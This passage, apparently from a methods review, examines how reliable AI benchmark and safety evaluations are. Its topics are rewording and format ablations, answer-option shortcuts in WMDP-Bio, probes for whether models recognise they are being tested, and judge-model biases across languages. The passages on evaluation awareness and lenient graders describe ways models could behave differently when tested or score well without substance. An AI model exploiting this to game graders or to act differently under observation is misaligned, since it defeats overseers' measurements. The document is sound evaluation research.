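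Lunardi and colleagues lean towards memorisation. The first and fifth rewordings gave the same average accuracy, 54%, so the original stood out from the rewordings. But it could also stand out because its author wrote it carefully and the rewordings lost something. Lunardi and colleagues instructed the rewording model to complete any sentence fragments naturally. In HellaSwag, one of the six benchmarks, the task is to choose how a passage continues, so completing the fragment may change the question. If memorisation were the cause, losses should also be larger on older benchmarks. They tended to be, but the trend was not significant, and six benchmarks were hardly enough to settle the matter.

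Navarro Carranza found that two small models scored 6 to 10 points lower on science questions after they were reworded, and suggested memorisation as a cause. However, the automatic checks on the rewordings covered only their length and whether they differed from the originals. Manual inspection showed that some rewordings had added or dropped information.

The July study argues that memorisation is not the whole explanation, because models often fail the original question and succeed on a rewording. Memorising the original should not have that effect. But even when a model has memorised part of the test, chance and ordinary sensitivity to wording produce both gains and losses, so the relevant question is whether the losses outnumber the gains.

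A more decisive test uses new questions. The tester writes items of the same kind and difficulty that no model can have seen, rewords old and new items by the same method, and compares how far the scores drop. Suppose the score drops 6 points on the old items and 4 on the new ones. The rewording process and ordinary sensitivity to wording account for about 4 points, leaving 2 for memorisation. The tester can also change a number in a question so that the right answer changes. A model that still gives the old answer has probably memorised it.

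### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, which tested 18 models, including the strongest current ones, on 544 newly written questions. Most people find the questions easy. One example is counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions were arranged in families of four closely related ones. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently across a family, those five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five could solve every family at least once in four tries.

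The researchers wrote the starting questions themselves and had not published them, so memorised wording can't explain the inconsistency. But chance could produce most of the drop. Four independent answers, each with a 96% to 98% chance of being correct, will all be correct only 85% to 92% of the time. The consistency score measures whether someone can rely on the model every time, but it doesn't show that rewording caused the failures.

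The test also varies more than a paraphrase ablation does. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the variants in a family may change the objects or the layout as well as the wording. Errors in visual perception, which have little to do with phrasing, accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four tries, so the exam overstates how often models fail easy questions in general.

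### Hacking tasks with different instructions

So far, only one comparable experiment covers dangerous capabilities. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests that government AI institutes ran together. In the cybersecurity part, testers from Britain, the EU and Australia gave two open models 40 professional-level tasks from the Cybench benchmark and 79 easier ones from InterCode. In each task, an agent explores a computer system to find a hidden string called a flag. The agents attempted every task ten times.

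The testers compared their standard instructions with two alternatives, one asking for more explicit reasoning and the other for step-by-step reasoning with a worked example. A statistical model of all the runs found no significant effect of the instructions, but average scores on InterCode were lower with both alternatives. One model dropped from 67.5% to 62.0% and 62.8%, and the other from 56.5% to 55.6% and 50.8%. On Cybench, scores were between about 8% and 11% with all three sets of instructions, so low that any effect would have been hard to detect.

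These results are compatible with a loss of a few points. The success rate of the model that fell to 62.0% varied by about 4.5 points between attempts. If it varied as much under the standard instructions, the difference between two ten-attempt averages has a standard error of about 2 points, so repeated runs of these tasks would not usually produce a drop of 5.5 points. The statistical model, however, estimated a single effect of the instructions across both benchmarks and both agents, so it could miss a loss confined to InterCode.

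Rewording such tasks is unlikely to change the scores much. Only the flag counts, so an agent can take any route and describe it in any words. The computer system also responds to every command, which gives an agent that has misread its instructions a chance to notice. In the exercise, the testers removed the agents' tool for running Python programs but left the instructions mentioning it. The agents mostly found workarounds, such as starting Python from the command line. Scores fell only slightly, though on InterCode the agents used 13 and 120 times as much text. Rewording might likewise make agents use more text without changing their scores.

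Feedback is probably the more important of the two reasons. GSM8K also grades only the final answer, yet whether a typical model got a question right still depended on the wording for at least a fifth of the questions. A model solving a word problem gets no signal that it has misread the question.

The testers varied the instructions but not the tasks. They also added a worked example, which changes the content as well as the wording. A real paraphrase ablation would reword the task descriptions, ideally starting with the InterCode tasks that an agent solves only sometimes, of which there were 39 for one model and 45 for the other. Testing five wordings of 45 tasks with ten attempts each would take 2,250 runs. A security specialist would have to check the rewordings, because a phrase such as "encoded text" may hint at the method, and removing the hint would make the task harder.

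### Questionnaires about values and personality

Alignment evaluations often have no outcome to check, such as a captured flag. A tester who wants to know what a model values may just ask it, and then the wording makes up most of the test. A model can tend to answer "no" without holding any view on the subject. To check for this, the tester asks both "Is it acceptable for the doctor to lie here?" and "Is it wrong for the doctor to lie here?" Suppose a model answers "no" to the first question 70% of the time and to the second 60% of the time. It accepts the lie 30% of the time under the first wording and 60% under the second. The midpoint of 45% is a fairer estimate than either, but the 30-point gap shows that it is still unreliable.

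Stronger models seem to answer more consistently when questions are reworded. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), a study of deception on harmless questions, tested this with several wordings of its yes/no questions. Models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini answered nearly all versions of a question the same way, while Llama 3.1's answers were closer to an even split. The questions had correct answers, though, and models may be less consistent on matters of opinion.

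The language of a questionnaire can also change its results. *AIPsychoBench* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gave six models 777 questions from 21 psychological scales in eight languages. The questions measure 112 traits and attitudes. On 43 of these traits and attitudes, scores in another language differed from the English scores by 5% to 20.2% of the maximum score. The largest difference was in Arabic, on a scale of how much people base their self-worth on God's love.

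The design makes it hard to tell how much of the variation in scores is due to language. Models often decline to answer personality questions, so the researchers told them to respond as a person taking a psychological test. That raised the share of usable answers from 70% to 90%, but it also moved scores by 2% to 3% on average, and by 4% or more on 26 of the 112 traits. So changing the preamble within one language can move scores by almost as much as the smaller differences between languages. With seven comparisons for each trait, at least one is also likely to look large by chance. Xie and colleagues did not reword the questions within each language, which would have shown how much scores normally vary with wording. A gap of 20% is still hard to explain by phrasing alone.

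Li, Kang and De Bie's tests of moral dilemmas in English and Chinese remain the better-controlled evidence that language can change a model's verdicts. The language of the reasoning mattered about twice as much as the language of the story.

A shift of this kind may be a real difference in the model's behavior rather than a measurement error. Xie and colleagues attribute the differences they found to the text a model learned each language from, which reflects the cultures of the people who wrote it. If so, a model may really give Arabic speakers more religious advice than it gives English speakers. That difference is part of the construct when the claim is about how the model treats its users. It is a confound only for a claim that the model has the same values in every language.

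The same reasoning applies to wording within a language. If a model rates a lie as acceptable when a user calls it "protecting a patient" and as wrong when the user calls it "deceiving a patient", users will encounter both answers. But the two phrases differ in meaning, since one supplies a motive, and a reasonable person might answer them differently. Before treating such a shift as instability, the tester has to check whether the two phrases mean the same thing, as with any other rewording.

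A tester could check whether a shift is real by giving the model ordinary requests for advice in English and Arabic, with no scale and no role to play, and having bilingual raters record how often religion comes up. If the advice differs in the same direction as the questionnaire scores, the scores reflect a difference in behaviour. If the advice is the same in both languages, the shift in scores probably came from the questionnaire's wording or translation.

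## Changing the format to see whether the score holds

A paraphrase ablation rewords a test, while a format ablation keeps the content and changes the layout or the type of answer. Changing the format can expose large errors, since Desai and colleagues found that a benchmark's format predicted its ranking of models better than its subject did.

Four versions are common:

| Change | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
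|---|---|---|
| Remove the question and show only the answer options | Options that give the answer away | Whether the model relies on those clues when it also sees the question |
| Reorder the options | A habit of picking a certain position | Clues that move with the option, such as its length |
| Remove the options and ask for a written answer | A model that recognises right answers but can't produce them | Anything covered only by questions that need their options |
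| Accept answers in any layout | Right answers that lost marks for presentation | Wrong answers that a lenient program now accepts |

### Rotating the answer options

Reordering the options is the simplest of the four format changes. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) describes a procedure in which the tester asks each question with *K* options *K* times, moving the last option to the front before each repeat. A question flips if the model doesn't choose the same option every time, and the flip rate is the share of questions that flip. If a question doesn't flip, the model gets it right in every order or wrong in every order, so the scores in any two of these orders can differ by at most the flip rate. If 12 of 200 questions flip, these reorderings can't move the score by more than 6 percentage points.

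Rotating the options also exposes a model that always picks the same letter. Each option appears in each position once, so such a model averages exactly 25% on four-option questions. The weakest models in the study by Lunardi and colleagues may have been picking the same letter every time.

*A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) compared several ways of prompting and found that some made models less sensitive to order without making them more accurate.

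The order of the answer options seems to matter little for strong models. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the options on the American law school admission test. After the shuffle, leading models' results changed on 0.5% to 6.2% of the questions, and small models' results changed on 25% to 30%. The small models gained about as many correct answers as they lost, which suggests that they were answering partly at random. Repeating the test in the original order would show how many answers change without shuffling.

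### WMDP-Bio without its questions

WMDP-Bio is a public test of 1,273 four-option biology questions. They cover knowledge that is related to biological weapons but not itself dangerous, and researchers often use the test to check whether a safeguard has removed hazardous knowledge from a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used it to test a different kind of safeguard, which filters text about hazardous biology out of the training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on filtered data.

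Three other models saw only the answer options, to show how much of the test a model could pass without the knowledge it is meant to measure. Random guessing would score 25%. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.7%, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. All three were right on the same 405 questions, or 31.8% of the test. Three random guessers would all be right on about 20 questions, and three models with these scores would all be right on about 180 if their correct answers were unrelated. The models must therefore have been responding to some of the same features of the options.

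Llama 3.3, which did best, is unlikely to have memorised the answers, because its training data reportedly ends in December 2023 and WMDP came out in March 2024.

One clue is length. A rule that always picks the longest option scores 46% without using any biology. A score in the forties on the full test is therefore very weak evidence of hazardous knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues dropped the 405 questions and kept the other 868 as a "robust" subset. The published scores imply that the three models would get 34%, 29% and 27% on this subset without seeing the questions. These scores are close to guessing, but that is partly because the subset leaves out questions these same models got right. A different model might use clues that these three did not.

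A model trained to look for clues in the answer options would probably find some that a prompted model misses. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B to pick the right option without seeing the question. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, it scored 23% when only prompted and 41% after training. The trained model scored 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag, a subset of HellaSwag that other researchers had selected to reduce such shortcuts. The "robust" WMDP-Bio questions could have the same weakness, since O'Brien and colleagues selected them by prompting models without training any.

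### Clues and knowledge in the options

The new subset changed what the test implied about O'Brien and colleagues' two filtered models. One of them had a stronger filter in the last stage of training.

| Model | All 1,273 questions | The 405 dropped questions | The 868 robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Weaker filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Stronger filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

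On the full test, the filtered models still score about 15 points above guessing, which looks like a good deal of remaining knowledge. On the robust questions, they score 9 or 10 points above guessing. The estimated effect of filtering changes less. Filtering removes 42% to 46% of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing on the full test, and 47% to 51% on the robust questions.

In the middle column, the filtered models scored 17 to 24 points lower than the unfiltered one on questions that models can supposedly answer by test-taking tricks. This is surprising, because removing biology texts shouldn't make a model much worse at picking the longest option. Many of the 405 questions probably require some biology, which a model can apply to the options even when the question is missing.

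There is direct evidence that models do this on ordinary tests. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave twelve models only the options from three general benchmarks and read a sample of their written reasoning. Some of it was shallow. For a question about which object would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the car engine because the other three options belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer found the answer.

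More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false ones or inferred the missing question. On ARC, the school science test, when a model guessed at the question before choosing an option, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time if it chose correctly and 9% if it chose wrongly. The written reasoning may not fully reflect how the models reached their answers, although it passed several consistency checks.

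*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a stricter rule. It counts a question as having a shortcut only if models can find the answer from the options alone and cannot reconstruct the question. When GPT-5 compared reconstructed questions with the real ones, it agreed with human annotators 82% of the time. Applying the rule to the 405 WMDP-Bio questions would separate those with faulty options from those that a knowledgeable model can work out.

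Repairing a test can also introduce new faults. MMLU-Pro used a language model to write extra wrong options and make the test harder. Scores fell, but some of the new options were implausible and some questions had more than one right answer. If the options of a hazardous-biology test were rewritten, a specialist would therefore need to review them, and the test would need another run with only the answer options shown.

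### Scoring each option by itself

O'Brien and colleagues also made a version of WMDP-Bio in which the model never sees the options side by side. It is sometimes described as open-ended, but the model doesn't write an answer. The program shows it the question, attaches one option at a time, and calculates

score = (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*,

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gives to the *i*-th token of the option, given everything before it. The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. Dividing by *n* keeps long options from losing just because they contain more tokens. This is called a cloze test. The researchers left out 197 questions that make sense only with all the options in view, such as those with "all of the above", which left 1,076.

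On this version, the filtered models did no better than guessing. The format also changed which safeguard scored best. The main alternative to filtering was circuit breaking, a training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text. It did slightly better than filtering on the robust multiple-choice questions but slightly worse on the cloze version.

Attacks on the filtered models also gave different results in the two formats. When the researchers altered a filtered model's internal activations to bring out hazardous knowledge, its multiple-choice score rose surprisingly far, but its cloze score did not. They suspect that the attack made the model better at taking tests without teaching it any biology. They offer a similar explanation for the odd finding that training filtered models on deliberately false biology often raised their scores.

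The filtered models might also have done worse because they had read fewer multiple-choice questions on biology. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and the one with the weaker filter on nearly 99,000 documents of multiple-choice material. Both gained about 2 points on the robust questions, so unfamiliarity with the format explains little of the difference.

A chance-level cloze score still doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge being tested. Chandak and colleagues measured how closely several ways of scoring one model on mathematics problems agreed with a program that checks written answers. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, cloze scoring reached 0.07 and ordinary multiple choice 0.26. A cloze test doesn't let a model work through the steps of a mathematics problem, so cloze scoring may do better on factual recall. Dividing by length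 could also favour options made up of long, predictable phrases. Scoring the options without the question would show whether it does.

Researchers still use the original multiple-choice format. *GROM* (2026) measures the success of its method for removing knowledge from models by the drop in accuracy on the full WMDP-Bio test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the chemistry part of WMDP in the same way, though it cautions that a forced choice doesn't directly measure the ability to misuse chemistry. A drop on the full test could mean that a model has lost knowledge, or that it has become worse at exploiting the answer options. Researchers can also report accuracy on the robust subset without further testing, because the answers already exist.

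### Asking for a written answer

Someone seeking help with a weapon asks a question without offering four answers to choose from, so written answers test a model's ability to give that help more directly than multiple choice does.

Chandak and colleagues propose a way to mark written answers. The tested model is given only the question, and a second model checks whether its answer means the same as the one in the key. On the mathematics problems, a checking model with only 1.7 billion parameters reached an agreement of 0.97. DeepSeek V3, a far larger model, reached 0.72 when it judged the answers without the key.

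On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, models scored over 20% lower when they had to write their answers instead of choosing from options, and the best model got 60%. Several models also changed places in the ranking. Testing written answers cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when they had options to consider.

The comparison covers only part of the original tests. Many questions depend on their options to show how specific the answer should be, and human annotators rejected more than half of the original questions. The remaining questions were more often about science and mathematics. A tester who converts a test this way should also report the multiple-choice score on those questions, because a lower score could otherwise come from the change in content.

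The matching model might also mark a response correct when it lists several possible answers. Chandak and colleagues did not test deliberate attempts to fool it.

### Relaxing the layout

For the fourth ablation, testers can often reuse answers they already have. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), an international competition for solving linguistics puzzles, the scoring program compared answers with the key line by line, so one missing line could cause every later answer to be marked wrong. Tidying the output before scoring raised a Claude Opus model's score from 61.0 to 75.1 and GLM-5.2's from 30.5 to 45.0. Models whose output was already clean kept the same score. As with the number formats in translated mathematics tests, the program had marked correct answers wrong because of their format.

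A more lenient scoring program isn't always more accurate. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) applied three extraction rules to one set of mathematics answers. A strict rule that looked for a marker before the final answer counted 1,159 as correct, and a rule that took the last number counted 1,192. A looser set of patterns counted only 720, because it often took a number from the middle of the working. For multiple choice, *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) uses a program that tolerates small variations in how a model presents its answer but still requires one of the listed letters or an explicit abstention.

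Sometimes a testing program can't extract an answer because the model hasn't given one. *Cascaded Information Disclosure for Generalized Evaluation of Problem Solving Capabilities* (2025) reports that a widely used program failed to extract an answer from more than 90% of the responses that Phi-4, a Microsoft model, gave on GPQA. The program had left out the markers that Phi-4's prompt format requires around a user's message, and the model often returned nothing. Changing the scoring could not have recovered those answers. With the correct markers and better instructions, the failure rate fell below 10% for most of the models tested.

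A tester can catch both problems by reporting the share of responses that contain no valid answer. *Script Fragmentation and Format* (2025) does this for English and Bengali. If the share is 2% in English and 30% in Bengali, the gap between the two scores is weak evidence of a difference in knowledge.

### How much sensitivity comes from rigid marking

Many researchers have reported that small changes to a test's instructions produce large changes in scores. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of this variation comes from how the answers are marked. The researchers ran seven models on six benchmarks with twelve templates each. The templates kept the same questions but varied the instructions and details such as whether the options had letters or numbers. They then compared the usual automatic marking with marking by a judge model that had the answer key.

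Gemma 2, a small open model, scored anywhere from 25% to 90% on ARC under the usual marking, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the judge it averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of half a point. Rankings became more stable too. For the same four open models, the average rank correlation between templates was:

| Benchmark | Usual marking | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.30 | 0.92 |
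| OpenbookQA (school science) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

The usual scoring for these three benchmarks takes the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer, so the model writes nothing, whereas the judge read written answers. The improvement therefore comes partly from reading the answers better and partly from giving the model a different task. WMDP results based on probabilities, including those in *GROM* and the *Beam Model Technical Report*, could be unstable in the same way.

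On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the usual marking program recognises equivalent expressions. Rankings were equally stable, at 0.96, whether that program or a judge model marked the answers. So a tester doesn't need a judge model if the marking program is good enough. A judge model has its own biases, and its preferences can change with the wording of its instructions. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), when equivalent instructions were worded differently, one judge preferred the same response on only seven of ten questions and another on eight.

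Hua and colleagues explain the largest swings in average scores well, but other kinds of sensitivity remain. On GPQA-Diamond, the correlation is 0.50, so the order of the four models still depends largely on the template. The paper's headline figure for that benchmark is 0.90, but it includes three commercial models, and a ranking is easier to reproduce when the models differ more in ability.

Their human check supports the same conclusion. Annotators marked the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all twelve templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were all right or all wrong. The template therefore changed the outcome on about a quarter of the questions, and on nearly half of the GPQA-Diamond questions, though Hua and colleagues take the 73% as a sign of stability. Faghih and colleagues found the same pattern with reworded questions.

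### Probes for test recognition

Format can also distort measurements that involve no right answers. A model that recognises a safety test might behave better during it than in ordinary use, so researchers want to know whether models can tell the difference. They can train a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. If the probe succeeds on new prompts, they infer that the activations represent whether the model is being tested. But benchmark questions usually have a rigid layout that user requests lack, so the probe may be detecting the layout.

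Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two with a 2×2 design that crosses format with context. Benchmark questions and casual user requests filled two of the cells. For the third, a language model rewrote user requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. For the fourth, Devbunova used opening lines from a dialogue-comprehension test, which are test material in a casual format. The usual kind of probe learned only from the first two cells, while a second probe learned from all four. The table gives the share of prompts that each labelled as a test:

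| Prompts | Usual training | Training on all four cells |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Tests in casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests in casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe's output matched the format almost perfectly. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect. Devbunova had also matched prompt lengths in the two training cells, so neither tone nor length explains the result.

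The second probe's success is harder to interpret. Its training data included examples from every cell, while the first probe was tested on two kinds of prompt that were not in its training data. All the user requests came from one collection of chats and the tests came from other datasets, so the second probe could have learned to recognise the chats' typical subjects. Neither probe labelled any of 920 prompts from two well-known safety benchmarks as tests, so even the better one would not work as a general test detector. The experiment covers only one model, Llama 3.1 8B.

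Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, extended the work to 37 open models and also asked the models whether a prompt came from a test. They report the chance that a model rates a random test prompt higher than a random ordinary one, where 0.5 is guessing. The best score fell from 0.71 on chat transcripts to 0.62 on Devbunova's prompts, and Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 0.68 to 0.51. These drops show that much of the models' apparent recognition of tests was recognition of their format.

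Nayan and colleagues tested probes on a set of 400 prompts, half of them multiple-choice questions about testing and oversight. Rewriting the prompts cut Gemma's accuracy from 58% to 34%, but a probe still separated the two kinds of prompt with a score of at least 0.98. The researchers conclude that the model keeps an internal representation of being tested even when it answers incorrectly.

Noël (2026) reports in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* that a classifier that only counts words scores 0.993 on the original versions of those 400 prompts, because the tests contain words such as "choice" and the user requests contain words such as "write". If the rewriting left enough of those differences, a probe could succeed without any representation of being tested. Running the word counter on the rewritten prompts would show whether it did.

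Noël also varied the text that announces a test, pairing six ways of announcing one with six ways of suggesting ordinary use and wrapping all 36 pairs around identical tasks. Across four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, larger models appeared to recognise tests better with 21 of the pairs and worse with the other 15. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variation in the probe's score. Adding more tasks would barely help, since the main problem is that the models' ranking changes with the announcement. Noël estimates that a fair comparison needs about nine pairs if the models differ as much as published results suggest. These findings concern the probes and don't settle whether models recognise tests.

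A tester can look for a change in behaviour instead of using the probe, but that needs the same care. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests with different introductions. The models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% of those that mentioned a grader, and 12.2% of those that described the situation as real. Without the last comparison, a tester would have mistaken a general effect of the added text for a reaction to being tested.

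## Checking whether the grader rewards language instead of substance

Written answers remove the clues that multiple-choice options provide, but somebody has to grade them. Suppose two laboratory plans contain the same fatal mistake, but one is a page of rough notes and the other is four confident pages with headings. If the grader fails the notes and passes the longer plan, the score measures writing rather than the ability to plan laboratory work.

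### Length, confidence and polish

Both people and judge models tend to favor longer text. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) reports that annotators chose the longer answer in roughly 70% of usable comparisons in a public collection of votes on chatbot answers. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), panels of judge models gave higher ratings to essays with more words and rarer words, and length was at least as closely associated with the rating as depth of argument was. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), judges' verdicts were more strongly associated with assertiveness than with verbosity or the acknowledgement of limitations.

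These are correlations, and longer answers may simply be better. Training experiments give stronger evidence. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to earn high marks from a judge model on medical questions. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the model's answers roughly doubled in length, and with another judge they nearly tripled. When the researchers repeated the GPT-4o-mini run with a penalty for length, the answers stayed close to their original length, and the score on a separate set of questions was 0.314, compared with 0.296 without the penalty. The extra text had added nothing that counted under the marking criteria. However, the test cut off very long answers, which may have lowered the wordier model's score.

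A lenient judge can give a wrong answer a high score even when the criteria are detailed. One question asked whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother, and the criteria required the answer to say no. The trained model argued that overriding the refusal could be justified. GPT-4o-mini gave this answer 4.99 out of 5, while a DeepSeek model gave it 1.96. The two judges disagreed strongly on about a quarter of 25,600 answers, and GPT-4o-mini gave the higher score in over 99% of those cases.

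Before attributing a changed verdict to style, a tester has to know how often the judge gives different verdicts on identical input. *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports that two older OpenAI models, asked 50 times to compare the same two answers, departed from their own majority verdict 13.6% of the time. On average, a majority vote needed 11 runs to have a 95% chance of matching the 50-run verdict. The answers were deliberately close in quality, so verdicts should vary less when one answer is clearly better.

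Bellibatlu and colleagues separated this noise from the effect of wording by sending each item to a judge four times, twice with each of two equivalent instructions. Rewording the instructions changed verdicts more than repeating them did. The effect of rewording was largest when judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, roughly three times the next largest effect. Yes/no questions about facts are therefore a better basis for grading than a general rating.

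### Judges that are less accurate in some languages

A judge that works well in English may work badly in other languages. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026), switching the language of the material flipped 10% to 14% of verdicts, despite instructions not to favour any language. Some of these flips could be the ordinary noise just described. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, includes a study in which judge models agreed with people significantly less in Bengali and Odia than in other languages.

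The best evidence on safety tests comes from two exercises that government AI institutes ran together. In the first, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) compared one judge model with human annotators on responses from two open models in ten languages, as they describe in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*. The prompts concerned crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's safeguards. The judge and the annotators disagreed about whether a response was acceptable in these shares of cases:

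| Language | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| English, Cantonese, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

The judge and the annotator disagreed most often about responses that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. One prompt was about whether a named person's hair could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the sample would need, mentioned legal considerations and recommended consulting a professional. The judge accepted the response because it was factual and contained a warning, but the annotator rejected it because the detail and tone seemed to endorse the test.

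The second exercise, which included the hacking tasks, also had tasks involving fraud or leaks of private information. For these, Seah and colleagues had two judge models and human annotators review the full record of what each agent did. The larger judge disagreed with the annotators in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the smaller one in 23% to 41%. For most types of task, disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. According to its developer, the smaller judge supports only English.

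Some of the judges' errors were basic. Judges classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. In another case, a judge noted that the agent had begun a harmful task but still recorded an outright refusal. The judges were mostly more lenient than people, but in Mandarin both were stricter. If a judge is lenient in one language and strict in another, the scores can differ even when the agent behaves identically in both.

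Kiswahili was among the languages with the least disagreement in the first exercise and among those with the most in the second. The judges and tasks had changed, so a tester can't assume that an accuracy figure from one test applies to another, even in the same language. With 156 tasks per agent in each language, differences of a few points also mean little.

Some of the disagreement reflects reasonable differences in judgment. The annotators themselves differed over whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Most languages in the first exercise also had few annotators to check one another's work.

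### Marking criteria from another country

The language of the marking criteria can also lower a score. HealthBench consists of 5,000 medical conversations, each with criteria that physicians wrote in English. In *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025) translated the conversations into Japanese and had GPT-4.1 mark Japanese answers against the English criteria. GPT-4.1's own Japanese answers scored 0.446, compared with its published English score of 0.479. That gap could come from the translated conversations, weaker Japanese answers or the marking.

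One case shows how grading can contribute to the problem. A person newly diagnosed with diabetes asked what to eat, and the model recommended tofu and natto, a dish of fermented soybeans. The criterion required advice to eat more protein to feel full, with examples such as tempeh, cottage cheese and Greek yogurt. The judge failed the answer partly because it lacked those foods. The judge's other objection, that the answer never advised eating more protein, was fair.

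In a later study, *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), Japanese physicians adapted the criteria for 79 conversations to Japanese medicine. A judge then marked the same answers under the translated and adapted criteria, both in Japanese. Its verdict changed on 17.7% of the modified criteria. It also changed on 7.3% of the unmodified criteria, which is the judge's ordinary noise. Changing only the wording made almost no difference to the average share of criteria met, so the main problem was the foreign medical content in the translated criteria.

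In one conversation about chest pain, a criterion worth nine points required the model to give Brazilian emergency numbers, and none of 54 answers met it. When the criterion required Japan's number (119) instead, 48 of the 54 answers met it. Yet the average score across 18 models rose by only 0.027 and their ranking stayed similar, because errors on individual criteria partly cancelled out.

Some evidence suggests that language affects grades apart from content. In exploratory checks, Liu and colleagues found that Spanish answers to Spanish questions often scored lower than English answers to the same questions, and that translating the criteria into Spanish raised the Spanish grades, but they give no figures. The higher grades may also mean that the judge is more lenient in Spanish, so a tester needs human labels to decide which version of the criteria gives more accurate grades.

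These are ordinary medical benchmarks, but a test of laboratory advice could have the same fault. If a criterion names an American supplier or a local brand of reagent, a correct plan that uses the equivalent available in Japan would fail.

### Correcting a score for grader error

If a tester knows how often a grader is wrong, a formula can remove the average error. Sensitivity is the share of truly right answers that the grader marks right, and specificity is the share of truly wrong answers that it marks wrong. The grader passes some right answers and some wrong ones, so

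observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply this correction to judge models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Statisticians have used the same correction for medical screening since 1978.

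Suppose a judge passes 30% of a model's answers. If its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.95, the true rate of correct answers is 0.25 ÷ 0.90, or 27.8%. If sensitivity is 0.80 and specificity is 0.75, the true rate is 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or 9.1%. Then about 91 of every 1,000 answers are right. The judge passes 73 of those and 227 of the 909 wrong ones, so about three-quarters of its passes are mistakes.

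The weaker judge overstates any true rate below 56%, which is where many dangerous-capability scores lie. Differences in judge accuracy can also create a false gap between languages. If a model's true rate is 20% in both English and Telugu, and the judge has the higher accuracy in English and the lower one in Telugu, the model will score 23% in English and 36% in Telugu.

To make this correction, a tester has to count wrong passes and wrong fails separately. The disagreement rates from the joint exercises combine the two, so they aren't enough. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other, but together they moved the overall rate by only 4 points.

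The number of human labels needed follows from the variance that Lee and colleagues give for the corrected rate:

variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² × *b*(1 − *b*)/*m*₀ + *θ*² × *a*(1 − *a*)/*m*₁] ÷ (*a* + *b* − 1)²,

where *p* is the observed rate, *θ* the corrected rate, *a* the sensitivity and *b* the specificity. The judge marks *n* answers, and people label a separate sample containing *m*₁ right answers and *m*₀ wrong ones. If *n* is very large and the labelled sample is random, a 95% margin of 5 points either way requires roughly these numbers of labels in each language:

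| | Sensitivity 0.95, specificity 0.95 | Sensitivity 0.80, specificity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected rate | 27.8% | 9.1% |
| Labels needed to correct the judge | 90 | 940 |
| Labels needed to estimate the rate without a judge | 310 | 130 |

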